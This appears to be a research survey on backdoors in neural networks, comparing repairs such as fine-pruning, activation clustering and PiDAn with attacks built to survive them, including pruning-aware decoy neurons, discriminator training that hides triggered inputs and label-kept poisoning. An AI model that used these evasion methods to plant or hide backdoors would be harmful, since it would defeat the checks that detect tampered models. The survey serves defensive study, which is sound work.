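# Backdoors that share features with a model's clean task, and what it costs to remove them

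## How backdoors are repaired and what it means for them to share features with the task

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means altering a share of the examples (the poisoning rate) so that the trigger appears together with the behaviour they want. Some designers also try to make the backdoor use the same internal features as the model's ordinary task, hoping that removing it will damage the task too. Attackers have an interest in making backdoors hard to remove in this way, and so do model owners who plant one as a watermark, a secret mark that shows where a copied model came from.

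The classic example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector of US traffic signs on photographs that included stop signs with a yellow square pasted on and the label "speed limit", the target class. The backdoored detector's clean accuracy, meaning its average accuracy on ordinary signs, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. Its attack success rate, the share of stop signs with the yellow square that it classified as speed-limit signs, was 90.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

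Ordinary testing won't catch the backdoor. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that a held-out test set contains no triggers, so the backdoor stays dormant. A defender has to look inside the model or repair it on suspicion.

### The two halves of a classifier

An image classifier can be divided into two parts, as in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image into a list of numbers, perhaps 512 of them. This list is the image's representation, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. The final layer is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

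A direction in the latent space is a unit vector along which activations vary with some property, such as the presence of the trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimate the backdoor direction in the usual way. They subtract the average representation of clean images from the average representation of the same images with the trigger added, then scale the result to length one. A neuron is a single coordinate of the latent space, whereas a direction can combine hundreds of neurons.

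### The standard repairs

The typical defender has the model and a small set of trusted examples without the trigger, but does not know what the trigger is. Clean-data repair is any attempt to remove the backdoor using only the model and those examples.

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on clean examples in the hope that the backdoor fades. A variant that takes less compute freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the final classifier. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023) tests both. Retraining only the classifier leaves the features unchanged, which limits what it can repair. If the representation of a stickered stop sign sits in the middle of those of the speed-limit signs, any linear layer that classifies the speed-limit signs correctly will also classify the stickered stop sign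 as a speed-limit sign.

Pruning repairs a backdoored network by deleting neurons. Gu and colleagues had noticed three groups of neurons in their detector's last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a repair on this observation in *Fine-Pruning*. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activity, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. With a tolerance of about 4% of accuracy, this cut attack success from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% in a speech recogniser and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. The method assumes that the network can do its clean task without the backdoor neurons. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) attributes the same assumption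 to most removal methods, which look for neurons that respond strongly to the trigger because normal predictions are thought to need those neurons less.

Fine-tuning alone only reduced attack success on the traffic signs from 99.1% to 92.1%, while pruning first and then fine-tuning reduced it to 28.8% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning alone does little because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient from clean data, so its weights don't change. An overlapping backdoor loses this protection because it uses neurons that are active on clean inputs.

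A defender who also has the training data can hunt for the poisoned examples themselves. The activation clustering of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, works class by class:

1. Train the network on the suspect data and save the last hidden layer's activations for every training example.
2. Take the examples of one class, compress their activations to a few dimensions, and split them into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
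3. Decide whether the split means anything. K-means returns two clusters whether or not poison is present, so this step carries the weight.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a clean class split into roughly equal halves, while a poisoned class split into a large clean cluster and a smaller poisoned one. They also used the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1, and they suggest treating a class as suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

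The method depends on latent separability, the tendency of triggered and clean inputs of the target class to form separate clusters in the network's representations. Training does not require these clusters, since both groups carry the same label and the final classifier could assign it equally well if they formed one cluster. Qi and colleagues give two explanations for why the clusters appear. One is that the network learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the image. The other is that the network learns a separate shortcut for the trigger that ignores the image's content, and there is no reason to expect two unrelated rules to produce similar representations. Separation can fail even when the attack was not designed to prevent it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021)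 gives the example of a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where poisoned and clean representations do not separate well.

### Three claims under one word

Researchers call a backdoor "entangled" with the task when they mean any of these:

- Proximity: triggered and clean inputs have representations that lie close together.
- Sharing: the same neurons, or the same directions, carry both the backdoor and the task.
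- Cost: removing the backdoor damages the task.

It is tempting to read these as a chain, in which proximity implies sharing and sharing implies cost. Neither step is safe.

Proximity in one layer can defeat clustering and classifier-only retraining even when the backdoor is easy to remove. Suppose one filter in an early layer detects only yellow squares, and its output switches on all the later features of a speed-limit sign. By the last hidden layer, a stop sign with a yellow sticker looks just like a speed-limit sign, so clustering finds nothing. But the clean task doesn't use the filter, so deleting it would remove the backdoor without harming the task. Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger in their backdoored classifiers of handwritten digits, though not in their traffic-sign detectors.

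A backdoor can share neurons with the task without sharing directions. Suppose the task uses two neurons in the pattern (1, 1) and the backdoor uses them in the pattern (1, −1). Each neuron contributes equally to the task and the backdoor, so pruning either neuron hurts both. But the two patterns are perpendicular, so deleting the backdoor's direction leaves the task's pattern unchanged. A researcher would therefore find complete overlap when comparing neurons but none when comparing directions.

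A backdoor can sometimes be removed without reducing clean accuracy even when it shares neurons with the clean task. Liu and colleagues deliberately trained a face recogniser so that clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. Plain fine-tuning cut attack success from 99.8% to 0% and raised clean accuracy from 97.4% to 97.8%. The task did not depend on the backdoor, and training on clean data could change the weights used by both.

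Repair can also reduce clean accuracy for reasons other than shared features. In one experiment, Min and colleagues replaced the final classifier with random weights, froze it, and retrained the feature extractor around it. Attack success fell steeply, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.7% to 91.8%, which they attributed to the random classifier. A model with no backdoor would presumably have lost accuracy too, so removal cost should mean the extra loss compared with a clean model that has had the same repair.

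### How much a shared direction costs

Two directions can be compared by their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For example, in a latent space with two coordinates, a backdoor direction of (1, 0) and a task direction of (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6.

An input that has the task feature at strength 1 sits at (0.6, 0.8). Deleting the backdoor direction sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 0.8). A classifier that still reads along the old task direction then gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 instead of 1. If the cosine between the backdoor and task directions is c, the classifier gets 1 − c². Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, express the same quantity as the squared length of the remaining part of the task direction.

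| Cosine c | Angle | Task signal left for an unchanged classifier | Stretch needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 99% | 1.01 times |
| 0.6 | 53° | 64% | 1.25 times |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 2.3 times |

Because the loss depends on the square of c, modest overlap removes little signal, and most of the loss occurs when overlap is high. The percentages measure the remaining signal and don't directly measure accuracy, which also depends on the classifier's margin. A classifier with a wide margin might stay accurate with 19% of its signal, while one with a thin margin might make errors even with 64%.

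Some real models fall at the low end of the table. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) took 33 backdoored image classifiers, used full knowledge of each trigger to find one backdoor direction per model, and deleted it from the weights. Average attack success dropped from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy dropped from 82.8% to 82.0%. The classifiers could do the clean task almost as well without those directions. This result is the baseline for any claim that removing a backdoor harms the clean task.

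The last column of the table concerns recovering the task signal. In the example, the second coordinate still carries the signal, but more weakly, and a refitted classifier can restore its full strength by multiplying that coordinate by 1.25. Samanta and colleagues prove more generally that a linear map that removes one direction and preserves the other exactly must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the two directions. Such a map exists whenever c is strictly between −1 and 1. The stretch also amplifies noise, which is why near-total overlap is still a problem.

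Choosing a map of this kind carefully is useful when the rest of the network stays frozen afterwards, as it often does in large language models. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) build one that deletes an unwanted concept, such as gender in a model that predicts professions, while preserving neighbouring concepts that the task needs. They also prove that if one then refits the final linear classifier without regularisation, every projection that deletes the same directions leads to identical predictions, so the choice among them makes no difference.

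Besides rescaling, retraining deeper layers can rebuild the lost feature on directions the deletion didn't affect. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports a similar effect for neurons. After two small language models were pruned and retrained, the removed concept came back, largely in neurons that had earlier represented similar concepts. So 1 − c² gives the loss right after the deletion, and that loss may be temporary.

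A repair can spare the clean task even when the backdoor and a task feature point in opposite directions (a cosine of −1), but it may suppress the backdoor without removing it. Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, forcing two features, A and B, onto opposite ends of one axis. These toy models contain no backdoor, but B can stand in for one. Deleting B's direction more than doubled the error on A, while training only B's output to stay near zero left A's error unchanged. But B was still in the network after that training, since restoring a single saved bias raised the score for detecting it from 0.504, about chance, to 0.820.

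### What the plots and scores measure

Much of the published evidence for overlap is visual. Qi and colleagues and Min and colleagues both use t-SNE, an algorithm that maps high-dimensional points into two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours close together. Their plots show triggered points either separated from clean ones or mixed with them.

t-SNE maps are easy to misread. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) shows that the sizes of clusters mean nothing, that the distances between them may mean nothing, and that random noise can form convincing clumps. The result depends heavily on perplexity, a setting that amounts to a guess at how many close neighbours each point has. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the same well-clustered map can come from strongly separated data or from data with almost no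 separation, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. A map can also hide real clusters. Adding one point at the centre of a dataset with two clear clusters was enough to merge them on the map.

This second error is the dangerous one for claims about overlapping backdoors. An attacker wants to show triggered and clean points mixed together, and t-SNE can produce that picture from data that other methods would separate easily. At best, the plot shows that the points are close together in one layer, not whether the backdoor shares features with the clean task or how removing it would affect that task.

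Scores computed in the original space, such as the silhouette score, are better evidence for the same narrow claim. The soft nearest neighbour loss, which researchers use for watermarks, and the entanglement ratio, which they use for image encoders, also measure how much two groups intermingle. Another option is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell triggered representations from clean ones. If the probe succeeds, the two groups are separable whatever the map looks like, but if it fails, a more flexible probe might still succeed.

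The cosine between a backdoor's direction and the task's direction measures how much they overlap, but an overlap well above chance can still be too small to matter in practice. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so a measured cosine of 0.1 is far beyond chance. Yet at that cosine, removing the backdoor's direction would remove only 1% of the task's signal.

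A single cosine can also miss overlap, because a task may use several directions. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add, so four task directions that each have a cosine of 0.45 with the backdoor together contain 81% of its squared length, as much as one direction with a cosine of 0.9. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found this in a backdoored language model, where most of the overlap with refusal (the model's declining of harmful requests) lay outside the main refusal direction. Principal angles extend the cosine to sets of directions. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses them to compare a backdoored model's weight changes with an approximately benign reference. Some directions lay within 30° of the reference, while others lay more than 70° away. The method treats the more distant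 ones as hijacked by the backdoor and deletes them.

No angle shows that the network actually uses a direction. For that somebody has to delete it and see what breaks.

### Two questions for any overlapping backdoor

To judge whether clean-data repair fails or damages the task, researchers need to measure the attack success rate and task performance after repair, and ideally put a clean model through the same repair for comparison. Even a very low attack success rate does not quite prove that the backdoor is gone, because it is usually measured only on the trigger that the attacker trained. Abad and colleagues ran several repairs that reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, then searched for different input patterns that moved representations along the old backdoor direction. Those patterns still worked more than 90% of the time.

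The second question is whether proximity makes the backdoor harder or easier to find. It clearly makes clustering less effective, but some other detectors don't use clusters. Trigger inversion, for instance, searches for an input change that activates a suspected backdoor, without knowing the real trigger. An attacker who reshapes a network to fool one detector may leave traces that another detects.

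## An early attempt to put the backdoor on neurons the task uses

An attacker who knows how a repair works can design a backdoor to survive it. In 2018, Liu and colleagues showed that pruning removes ordinary backdoors. They then trained a backdoor into neurons that the clean task also uses, and pruning could not remove it. They argued that sharing these neurons makes the backdoor vulnerable to fine-tuning.

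They used three networks. The face recogniser could identify 1,283 people, but it identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The speech recogniser identified spoken digits, and a certain noise pattern made it report the next digit up. The traffic-sign detector misread signs that had a Post-it note on them. The attacker wanted any wrong answer on these signs, not a particular one, so any mistake on a sign with a note counts as a success. This makes it much harder for the defender to reduce the attack's success rate to zero.

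### Why pruning worked on ordinary backdoors

In the face and speech networks, Liu and colleagues found neurons that respond only to the trigger, like those in Gu and colleagues' detector. Their explanation is that a network has more neurons than its task needs, and training puts the backdoor in the spare ones.

When a defender prunes the last convolutional layer, the first deletions have no effect because neither clean nor triggered inputs activate those neurons. The next deletions remove neurons that only the trigger activates, so attack success collapses while clean accuracy barely changes. Further deletions remove neurons necessary for the clean task, so accuracy falls and the defender stops. In the three networks, attack success collapsed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned.

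The defender cannot see the collapse because they have no triggers to test with. So the method depends on the backdoor's neurons being less active on clean inputs than the task's neurons.

### Moving the backdoor onto shared neurons

The pruning-aware attack breaks that ordering. It assumes an attacker who controls the whole of training and hands over a finished network. The attacker trains the network on clean data, removes the idle neurons, and trains the backdoor into the smaller network that remains, where it has to use neurons that the clean task also uses. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back in a state that keeps them idle. A defender who starts with the least active neurons will delete these decoys and leave the backdoor in place.

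Clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons. About 84% of the neurons in the face recogniser's last convolutional layer stayed idle on both kinds of input. In the traffic-sign and speech networks, only 3% and 15% of the layer's neurons, respectively, were active. Sharing neurons did little harm to attack success or clean accuracy on faces and speech. On traffic signs, however, the attack success rate without a defence fell from 99% to 90%, and clean accuracy was about 3 points lower than with the ordinary backdoor.

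The backdoor and the clean task overlap in the neurons they use, but not necessarily in their directions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor could work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or could depend on how strongly a neuron fires. They plotted only each neuron's average activation, which cannot show whether the directions overlap too.

The attack worked as intended against pruning alone. In the face recogniser, pruning reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before attack success dropped. In the speech recogniser, pruning until attack success fell to 13% reduced accuracy by 4% with the ordinary backdoor and by 55% with this one. On traffic signs, pruning reduced clean accuracy while attack success stayed high.

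### The case for fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning alone does little to ordinary backdoors because idle neurons get no gradient from clean data. A neuron that fires on a clean example does get a gradient, which for each incoming weight equals the input on that connection times the sensitivity of the loss to the neuron's output. Clean fine-tuning can therefore change neurons that the backdoor shares with the clean task, and their defense against their own attack relies on this.

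If this is right, fine-tuning should work better on the pruning-aware backdoor than on the ordinary one. Each cell in the results table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

| Task | Backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.8 |
| Faces | Pruning-aware | 99.8 / 97.4 | 0 / 97.8 | 0 / 97.7 |
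| Speech | Ordinary | 77.0 / 99.0 | 43.5 / 99.0 | 2.0 / 98.8 |
| Speech | Pruning-aware | 78.0 / 98.8 | 52.0 / 98.8 | 0 / 98.6 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1 / 84.9 | 92.1 / 85.7 | 28.8 / 87.3 |
| Traffic signs | Pruning-aware | 89.9 / 82.0 | 41.9 / 87.2 | 36.6 / 87.4 |

Only the traffic-sign results fit the prediction. There, fine-tuning barely weakened the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the success rate of the pruning-aware one. On faces it removed both completely, even though the ordinary backdoor was on neurons that fine-tuning wasn't supposed to affect. Presumably fine-tuning also changed earlier layers, which changed the signal reaching those idle neurons. On speech, contrary to the prediction, the pruning-aware backdoor survived fine-tuning slightly better than the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues give one figure per combination and no spread across training runs, so the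 speech gap could be chance.

They concluded that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the ordinary backdoor. Their traffic-sign results support this, but in their speech results the pruning-aware attack was more successful. Their advice that defenders prune first and then fine-tune is better supported. In all six rows, this combination, which they named fine-pruning, left attack success no higher than fine-tuning alone did, and it never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

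On the speech network, fine-tuning alone left the pruning-aware backdoor with a 52% attack success rate, but fine-tuning after pruning reduced it to zero. This is puzzling because pruning is supposed to remove only decoy neurons, leaving fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. If the deleted neurons had been doing nothing, deleting them should not have mattered so much. Pruning may have gone far enough to damage the clean task, which would have given fine-tuning larger errors to correct and so made it change the shared weights more.

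Because the speech backdoor shared neurons with the clean task, removing it by pruning alone greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Pruning and then retraining could remove it with a loss of only 0.2 points.

### Why an active neuron may still not change

Liu and colleagues recognised that an attacker might get around their defence by supplying weights that are already near a minimum of the loss on clean data but still contain the backdoor. Fine-tuning would then barely change the weights. They could not rule this out, and they had tested only convolutional networks.

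Later measurements suggest that ordinary poisoning can produce this situation. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored classifier of small photographs for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean training data. The trigger was a second image blended into the photograph. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. At the start of fine-tuning, the gradients were small across all 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, and the neurons most involved in the backdoor received no larger updates than the rest.

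The 2018 argument is based on whether a neuron is active and leaves out how sensitive the loss is to its output. If the network already classifies the clean examples correctly and confidently, that sensitivity is close to zero, so fine-tuning barely changes the neuron's weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, add that fine-tuning changes a network less at a moderate poisoning rate than at a high one, because the network fits the clean data better at the moderate rate.

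*DF-LoGiT* (2026) provides a sharper counterexample, a backdoor in a vision transformer, which is an image classifier that treats a picture as a sequence of patches. The neurons that carry the backdoor are active on clean inputs, so pruning misses them. Pruning reduced clean accuracy from 78.9% to 74.4%. Fine-tuning afterward could recover accuracy but did not remove the backdoor, although by the 2018 argument it should have been able to repair those active neurons.

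### How fine-pruning fared afterwards

Whether ordinary backdoors use idle neurons, as first observed, depends on how the attacker trains the network. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, varied settings such as the learning rate, batch size and initial weights. With some settings, the same sunglasses backdoor used neurons that clean faces also activated, although nobody had designed it to. Fine-pruning then kept clean accuracy at 97.2% but left attack success at 96%. It brought attack success below 20% for only one of nine backdoors.

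*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up whose authors include all three designers of fine-pruning, reached a similar view. It found several backdoored networks in which clean and triggered inputs excited the same neurons. Pruning those neurons greatly reduced accuracy, and retraining could not restore it. Its sunglasses network has the same initial accuracy and attack success as Veldanda and Garg's, to two decimal places, so it is probably the same network. This time fine-pruning reduced attack success to 30%, and clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 91.4%. The two results appear to reflect the same trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy, with heavier pruning in the second. But it is unclear how much of the 6.5-point loss comes from shared neurons, because there is no equally pruned clean network for comparison.

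This unplanned sharing seems to extend beyond photographs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) covers backdoors in spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, planted with poisoned examples that keep their correct labels. Pruning left attack success unchanged in three of the tested combinations and did not clearly reduce it in the others. The authors suggest that the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean examples already use. They expect that fine-tuning would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues argued, but the paper does not include a fine-tuning test. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports another test of pruning without fine-tuning, in which attack success stayed near 100% until almost all 512 filters were gone and clean accuracy had also collapsed.

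Zhu and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the full method on ten backdoors in the same type of classifier. On average, it left 22% attack success, against 39% for fine-tuning alone, but the individual results ranged from under 1% to 79%. The 79% result was for a backdoor whose poisoned images kept their correct labels. Fine-tuning alone had reduced that backdoor's success rate to 11%, which contradicts the advice to prune first.

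*CatBack* (2025) reports a similar split for transformers for tabular data. In one of the two architectures tested, fine-pruning removed the backdoor on two-class tasks with little data, but it failed on large datasets even when it deleted up to 90% of the neurons in the pruned layers. *CatBack* speculates that the model uses more neurons on harder data, which would leave fewer idle ones for a backdoor.

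The clearest recent figures come from *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), which counts a backdoor as removed when attack success falls to 5% or less. By that standard, fine-pruning removed the simple *BadNets* patch backdoor in all 11 runs. On four other kinds of backdoor, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and a variant that uses a fine-tuned copy as a teacher succeeded in 1 of 69 attempts in total. The threshold is strict, so some of those failures may still have greatly reduced attack success.

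Xu and colleagues also applied the same repair to a practically clean twin of each network, which the 2018 experiments had not done. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of the *BadNets* models' twins by about 1 point, although they had no working backdoor to remove. The loss depended on how much clean data the defender had. Networks without a backdoor lost 3.8 points with 1% of the data and 0.3 points with all of it. The *BadNets* models lost less than their twins, but they had started about 2 points lower, and Xu and colleagues warn that the difference does not isolate the effect of removing a backdoor. A loss of about a point after fine-pruning is therefore not evidence that the backdoor and the task share neurons or features.

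Backdoors are still hard to remove from traffic-sign detectors. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning, pruning, the two combined and a stronger form of fine-tuning on modern detectors, giving the defender 100 clean images of signs. The best of the four left a median attack success rate of 65%. Their own method, which fine-tunes on images perturbed to provoke the kinds of mistake a backdoor causes, lowered that rate to 4% and reduced the detector's clean performance by at most a tenth.

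Some attackers still choose idle neurons. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes backdoors in AI agents that occupy neurons with little measured effect on benign predictions. Those neurons are natural candidates for the pruning Liu and colleagues proposed, but it is not known whether pruning would remove these backdoors.

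## Hiding triggered inputs among clean ones in the representation

The pruning-aware attack made clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons, but it did not try to make the activations alike. A detector that compares whole representations, such as activation clustering, might still have told the inputs apart. Two later attacks target such detectors. The attacker controls the training itself in the first attack and only a small part of the training data in the second.

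### Training against a discriminator

In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) train the backdoored network alongside a discriminator, a second network that predicts from an input's representation whether the input had the trigger. The backdoored network learns both to give the labels the attacker wants and to produce representations that make the discriminator's predictions inaccurate.

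Let H(x) be the representation of an input x, f(x) the predicted class, and y the label that the attacker wants, which is the true label for a clean input and the target class for a triggered one. B(x) is 1 if x has the trigger and 0 otherwise. The discriminator D minimises its own error, L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)). The backdoored network minimises

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x)).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second term is subtracted, so the total loss falls as the discriminator's error grows, and λ sets the weight of this term. If training succeeded perfectly, triggered and clean representations would have the same distribution, and no detector using only that layer could separate them.

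A working backdoor can't reach that ideal, at least with this objective, because the discriminator compares triggered inputs with clean inputs of every class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the network is accurate on clean inputs and sends 97% of triggered inputs to the target class. Only about 10% of clean inputs get the target label. The final layers compute the label from the representation, so the discriminator can do the same and predict "triggered" whenever the label is the target class. It will be right on 97% of triggered inputs and about 90% of clean ones. The network can prevent this only by sacrificing attack success or clean accuracy. But clustering examines one class at a time, so to defeat it the attacker only needs triggered inputs to blend in with the clean inputs of the target class.

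Tan and Shokri also describe a simpler attack on one defence, which reconstructs the trigger, compares each neuron's average activation with and without it, and prunes the neurons with the largest differences. The attacker shrinks the activations of the backdoor's neurons so that the differences look small, while the later layers still respond to them. In a traffic-sign classifier, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. Against the modified backdoor, it deleted neurons that the clean task depended on, and attack success rose as accuracy fell. The same neurons carry the backdoor as before, only at a much lower amplitude, so a backdoor can cause pruning to damage the clean task without sharing anything with it.

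### How the filters did

Tan and Shokri ran the discriminator attack on VGG and DenseNet networks, using CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with a small white square as the trigger on 5% of the training images. They tested it against two filters, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which try to find and discard the poisoned training examples before the network is retrained. Spectral signatures finds the direction along which a class's representations vary most and discards the examples furthest out along it. If the poisoned examples form a distant group, they largely determine that direction and end up at its far end.

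Each cell gives the result for an ordinary backdoor, then for one trained with the discriminator.

| Network and data | Poison left by spectral signatures | Attack success after spectral signatures | Attack success after activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% → 63.0% | 1.1% → 97.3% | 1.7% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1.5% → 68.5% | 0.0% → 89.9% | 0.0% → 91.4% |
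| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% → 46.9% | 1.5% → 97.3% | 1.9% → 96.2% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 0.6% → 54.4% | 0.3% → 90.3% | 1.1% → 74.3% |

Both filters failed, but on the traffic signs, triggered images still differed systematically from clean ones. Spectral signatures discarded 69% of the target class there. Deleting that many examples at random would have left about 31% of the poison, but the filter left 54% and 69%. Doing worse than chance means that the triggered signs tended to lie closer to the centre than clean ones, rather than further out. On CIFAR-10 the filter was much closer to chance.

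The performance of activation clustering also varied. Tan and Shokri scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split and about 0 for a random one. Ordinary backdoors scored at least 0.979. With the discriminator, the score for VGG fell to 0.0006 on CIFAR-10 but only to 0.642 on traffic signs. Even that fairly good split left enough poison for the attack to succeed 74.3% of the time after retraining. The test also favored the defender, because Tan and Shokri assumed that it always discards the cluster with the higher share of poison.

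Tan and Shokri then tried the pruning defence on the VGG network for CIFAR-10. It removed an ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but removing the one trained with the discriminator reduced accuracy to 20%, where guessing gives 10%. This drop may come from pruning the wrong neurons rather than from neurons shared between the backdoor and the clean task. The defence ranks neurons by the difference in average activation between clean and triggered inputs, and the discriminator shrinks those differences. Once they are small, the ranking is close to arbitrary, and deleting enough neurons arbitrarily will ruin any network. Tan and Shokri left two of the four combinations of network and data out of their pruning tests because pruning had failed there even on the ordinary backdoor. They did not test fine-tuning on clean data, so their results cover only evading filters and one kind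 of pruning.

### Two replies to the discriminator

Representations can overlap without having the same structure. Imagine two sheets of paper that pass through each other. Near the crossing, points from both sheets mix, and no gap separates them, but each sheet still has its own orientation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, base a detector on this idea. For each class it works as follows:

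1. Find the main directions along which the class's representations vary, enough of them to cover 95% of the variance. Most of the examples are clean, so these directions mostly describe clean examples.
2. Remove the part of every representation that lies along those directions. Clean examples should have little left.
3. Give each example a weight, with the squared weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted sum of the leftovers is as long as possible. Triggered examples tend to have leftovers that point the same way, so they get large weights.
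4. Check whether the weights fit two bell curves better than one. An anomaly index compares the result with those of the other classes, and a class with an index above 3 counts as poisoned.

If the columns of X are the representations and the columns of P are the main directions, the third step finds the unit vector a that maximises aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it's quick to solve.

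PiDAn detected poisoned examples well even where clean and triggered representations were hard to separate. In three traffic-sign classes, a linear classifier given the true labels separated them with only 68% to 77% accuracy. Across three kinds of backdoor and two datasets, PiDAn identified 95% to 99% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 3% to 13% of the clean ones. Activation clustering struggled in the same tests because clean and poisoned classes had similar silhouette scores. With the lower threshold that Chen and colleagues had suggested, 0.10, it flagged 38% to 62% of the clean classes, and with the upper one, 0.15, it missed nearly all the poisoned classes. None of these backdoors had been designed to evade clustering by using a discriminator.

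Wang and colleagues then ran the discriminator attack at increasing values of λ. The anomaly index of the poisoned class fell but stayed above 3, while the backdoored model's accuracy dropped to about 20% at the highest values. This drop would be expected if hiding from the discriminator conflicts with classifying correctly, though poor tuning may also have contributed, since Tan and Shokri had used values in the same range. A classifier with 20% accuracy is useless to an attacker, so only the results at lower λ matter, and PiDAn detected the poisoned class there too. PiDAn can miss sparse poison, however. For other backdoors, the index was about 2, below the threshold, when the poisoned examples numbered only 5% of the clean ones. The discriminator test covered only detection, and Wang and colleagues did not try to repair the model.

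A defender also doesn't have to use the attacker's network. Both filters need the training data, and anyone who has the data can train a new network without a discriminator and look for clusters there. Tan and Shokri's results for ordinary backdoors suggest this would work, since the same filter left at most 2.4% of the poison. Their attack therefore mainly threatens defenders who have to rely on representations from the attacker's network.

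*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a training-time defence that steers clean and poisoned examples into different branches of the network. The paper tests it against an attacker who makes the features of poisoned images resemble those of benign ones. The defence raised clean accuracy from 75.6% to 90.0% and reduced attack success from 80.8% to 1.9%. The paper attributes this to the fact that the attacker's loss enforces the resemblance, so little of the resemblance carries over to a model trained without that loss.

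### Hiding with poisoned data alone

An attacker who only supplies data can't add a term to the loss. The victim trains the network normally, which usually separates triggered inputs from clean ones in the representation. Qi and colleagues attribute this separation to an excessively strong trigger signal and a separate shortcut, and they designed their attack around both explanations.

Both explanations depend on the trigger always coming with the target label. Qi and colleagues change this by leaving the correct label on some of the triggered examples. Suppose the target class is "aeroplane" and the training set contains a triggered photograph of a dog labelled "dog". If the network learns an overwhelming aeroplane signal for the trigger, it will misclassify this photograph, and training will weaken the signal. The shortcut "trigger means aeroplane" also gives the wrong answer. The network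 can fit both groups of triggered examples only by using the trigger together with other features of the image. Because the attacker chooses at random which images keep their labels, no sensible rule separates the two groups, and the network has to rely on incidental details of particular images.

Qi and colleagues' measurements show that triggered and clean representations end up closer together. They did not measure whether the backdoor and the task share features, but inferred from the way the attack works that trigger and image features mix.

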